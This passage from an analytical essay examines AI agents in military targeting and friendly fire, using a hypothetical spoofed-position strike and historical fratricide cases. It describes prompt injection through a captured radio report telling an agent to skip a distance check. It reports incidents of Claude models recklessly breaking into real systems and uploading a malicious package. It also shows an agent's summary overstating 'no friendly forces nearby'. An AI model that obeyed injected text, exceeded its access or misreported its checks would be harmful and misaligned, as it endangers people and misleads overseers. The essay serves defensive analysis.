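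Allied rules are similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies what evidence the responsible person must see. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI.

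### A friendly unit 150 metres from the target

No published finding on the American jets lost to friendly fire between 2024 and 2026 attributes a loss to an AI agent or to falsified data. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) uses the loss of three F-15Es as a warning about AI but offers no evidence that AI was involved. The cause of that shootdown is still not public, and armed forces might classify a case caused by an AI agent, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

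In a hypothetical example, a friendly platoon is 150 metres from an enemy vehicle, but false satellite signals have caused the platoon's tracker to report a position 900 metres from the vehicle. The rule for the chosen weapon requires at least 500 metres between the target and any friendly unit. A drone whose own position is correct has found the vehicle, and an AI agent has the task of preparing a strike.

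The agent asks the shared map for friendly units near the target. The map returns one icon, 900 metres away, with a report eight seconds old and a stated accuracy of five metres. The agent compares the 900 metres with the 500-metre minimum and records that the check has passed. Adding the stated five metres as a safety margin would not change the result. The agent has done the arithmetic correctly and followed the rule.

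The agent then writes a summary for the approving officer: "No friendly forces nearby." A complete version would read: "The nearest friendly unit on the map is 900 metres away. This position comes only from the unit's own satellite receiver, and nobody has confirmed it. Units that are not reporting would not appear." The short version turns an unconfirmed report about one unit into a statement about the whole area. It also omits the distance, which might have led a careful officer to ask how certain the position was.

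The officer sees the summary, the drone's picture of the enemy vehicle and a note that the distance check has passed. If the officer opens the map to make sure, it shows the same icon in the same false place. The officer approves the strike. A person has made the decision, as the Pentagon promises for Agent Network, but without any new evidence of where the platoon is. An officer who had just spoken to the platoon by radio might have stopped the strike.

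Other agents can make the position look better supported than it is. Suppose a second agent copies "no friendly forces nearby" into the order for the aircraft, and a third reviews the order against the rules. The third agent finds that the map, the summary and the order agree. The fusion formula for related reports treats these as three sources with a correlation of 1, which is equivalent to a single source. Even if the third agent repeats the distance check on the map, it will get 900 metres again.

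The drone's video could make things worse. It might show the platoon's vehicles 150 metres from the enemy, where the map has no friendly icon. An agent that applied the old rule of "guilt by association" would label them as more enemy vehicles. Because of the false position, the platoon would then become a second target instead of going unnoticed near the first.

The agent does not need to know the platoon's true position to avoid this mistake. It only needs to know that the reported one could be badly wrong. The distances in the example mean that the report is off by at least 750 metres (900 − 150) and at most 1,050 metres (900 + 150). If the agent adds an uncertainty *E* to the required distance, it will stop the strike whenever

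900 < 500 + *E*

so any *E* above 400 metres is enough. A map that had marked satellite positions in the area as doubtful, with a possible error of one kilometre, would have stopped the strike.

If the margin were always 1,500 metres instead of 500, strikes would need extra confirmation across nine times as much area around each friendly icon. It makes more sense to widen the margin only where there are signs of interference, or where a friendly position depends on a single receiver.

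A radio call could also reveal the error, but not if the agent asks the platoon for its coordinates, because the platoon will read out the same false ones. If the agent asks how far away the enemy vehicle is, the platoon will answer 150 metres, although the distance on the map is 900 metres. The agent should then stop, because it cannot tell from the two numbers alone which one is wrong.

The agent should also pass on the distance, age, source and confirmation status of each friendly position as separate fields that other software cannot drop when summarizing. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) similarly recommends displays that show where data came from and when sensors last updated. In the example, the report was only eight seconds old, so its age alone would have been reassuring. The confirmation status would have helped most, because it would have shown that nobody had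 confirmed the position.

### Hidden instructions and false facts

An enemy can try to mislead an agent by hiding an instruction in the material it reads. For example, the enemy might use a captured radio to send a report that includes an instruction to skip the distance check. Security engineers call this prompt injection. It works when an AI model treats text from a report as an order from its user. Developers can filter out such text, train the model to ignore it, or prevent the agent from skipping the check whatever it reads.

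The platoon's false position is a pair of coordinates in the normal format, from the expected sender, and the agent is supposed to use it. Nothing in the report itself distinguishes it from a true position, so a filter that removed it would also have to remove true ones. Because the false position contains no instruction, an agent that resisted every hidden instruction would still approve the strike.

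Some false statements fall between these two kinds. A message that a platoon "has withdrawn to the north" gives no order, but an agent may respond by removing the platoon from its list of nearby units. A filter that looks for commands would miss it. Protecting against false facts therefore requires comparing them with evidence that the enemy has not also altered, and limiting what the agent may do based on one report.

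*AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) describes a more ambitious version of this threat. An enemy using AI could gradually shape what a team of autonomous systems observes, what its members tell each other and what they learn about the results of their actions. The team could break down without any single component failing. The platoon example is a simple version of the same failure, since every piece of software in it works as designed. The position paper argues for studying the problem but does not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

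### How models handle false and conflicting data

Panda's drone simulations showed how much harm plausible false positions can do to a system steered by an AI model. The model controlled the drones' movement and wrote no summaries, so the results do not show how often false positions would deceive a targeting agent.

Shao and colleagues' work on language models is closer to the problem of the three agreeing documents. They found that a blanket instruction to count related reports as one made some models less accurate, so an agent needs to know which reports share a receiver.

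The most worrying recent evidence comes from tests of hacking skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

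In these incidents the models' instructions contained false information, while the evidence from their surroundings was true. The platoon example reverses this if the agent's instructions are sound and the map is false. But targeting instructions can also be wrong. An agent's instructions might describe the map as verified, for example, and a drone might then show vehicles where the map has none. If the agent discounted the video as the Claude models discounted signs of the real internet, it would rely on the map and continue the strike. Contradictory evidence may therefore not be enough to make an agent stop.

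Four incidents are too few to show how often models do this, and hacking tests differ from military planning in many ways. To test targeting properly, researchers could give an agent the same strike request with a true or a false friendly position, and with or without a drone image that contradicts it. They would record how often the agent stopped and whether its summary mentioned the conflict. They would also have to count unnecessary stops, since an agent that refused every strike would otherwise get a perfect score.

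Defense One quotes the software executive Vishal Sikka's argument that language models are bound to make mistakes on tasks that require more computation than they can perform. Even if he is right, that limit matters less here, because any computer can compare 900 with 500. A more capable model would help only if it treated the position as possibly false or looked for other evidence.

### Whether agents would reduce fratricide

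The case for agents is strong because so many friendly-fire incidents involve available information that nobody used. An agent could check every proposed strike against every friendly position, flight schedule and recent radio report, as carefully in the tenth hour of a shift as in the first, and record each check. If someone discovered that a receiver was giving false positions, the correction could reach every agent at once, whereas people in different headquarters might keep using the old position for hours.

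Machines can also wait before firing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the researcher Larry Lewis's argument that an uncrewed system can move closer to a possible threat to identify it, because losing a machine is better than killing someone on your own side. This would have done little to help the Patriot crew in the Tornado case, who thought a missile was coming straight at them. It is more useful for a drone that can take a second look at the vehicles near a target.

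The case against agents is that they would make mistakes with the same speed and consistency. Small Wars Journal warns that a fault in one AI model would recur wherever that model is used. It recommends testers with the authority to block a system, permanent records of what the model received, and commanders who can switch it off quickly. Testing would be good at finding models that mistake allied vehicles for enemy ones, but less useful against a false position, which can mislead even a faultless model. The records and the off switch therefore matter more against false positions.

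Both arguments can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on each of 100 days, 100 strike requests would endanger friendly troops, and the check should stop them all. On one of those days, a false feed used by both the human staff and the agents makes every request look safe, so both let all 100 through. On the other 99 days, the staff misses 5 percent of the dangerous requests and the agents miss none. The staff would let through 595 dangerous strikes in total (99 × 5 + 100) and the agents 100. Agents are much safer on these assumptions, although all their mistakes fall on a single day.

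The result changes if agents also speed up the decisions. The number of strikes affected by a false feed is roughly the number of decisions per hour multiplied by the hours before anyone notices. At six decisions an hour, a feed that goes unnoticed for half an hour affects three strikes. At 120 decisions an hour it affects 60, and someone would have to notice within 90 seconds to keep the number at three. A force would get most of the benefit, with much less of the risk, if it used agents to check more carefully at the old pace instead of mainly to strike faster.

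The 1994 shootdown is the best historical argument for agents, because software with the AWACS data or the Army's flight plans could have matched the Black Hawks' replies with the fighter pilots' reports. But an agent that had only the fighter pilots' one-page timeline would have found no helicopters on it and could have reported that the zone was clear. In 1994, people passed on the same omission when they assured the lead pilot that nothing had changed.

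In the 2001 strike, an agent could have caught the error only if it had received the air controller's own position as well as the target's. It could also have done harm by sending the coordinates to several aircraft at once. That would have removed the pause in which the B-52's navigator asked for confirmation, and several bombs could have fallen on the hilltop.

The Patriot cases of 2003 give the critics the most support. Patriot's computer was not subject to fatigue, but it still labelled a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The battery had no data link to its headquarters, so an AI agent there could not have checked the track against friendly flight plans either. The problem also extended beyond one battery. The overly broad criteria were a general feature of the system, and in Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries made the same mistake within seconds. Small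 Wars Journal understates this when it attributes the 2003 failure to a single battery's identification system and contrasts it with an AI failure today, which it writes would be replicated everywhere.

Human approval did not reliably catch these errors. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account, in which nobody at the headquarters meant to fire yet. In the Tornado case, however, the crew clearly chose to fire and relied on the computer's label.

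The Army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. According to the Army manual that Brookings quotes, crews may still engage anti-radiation missiles automatically and typically do. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the rule would not have protected it. A requirement for human approval can fail in the same way if it applies only after software has classified an object.
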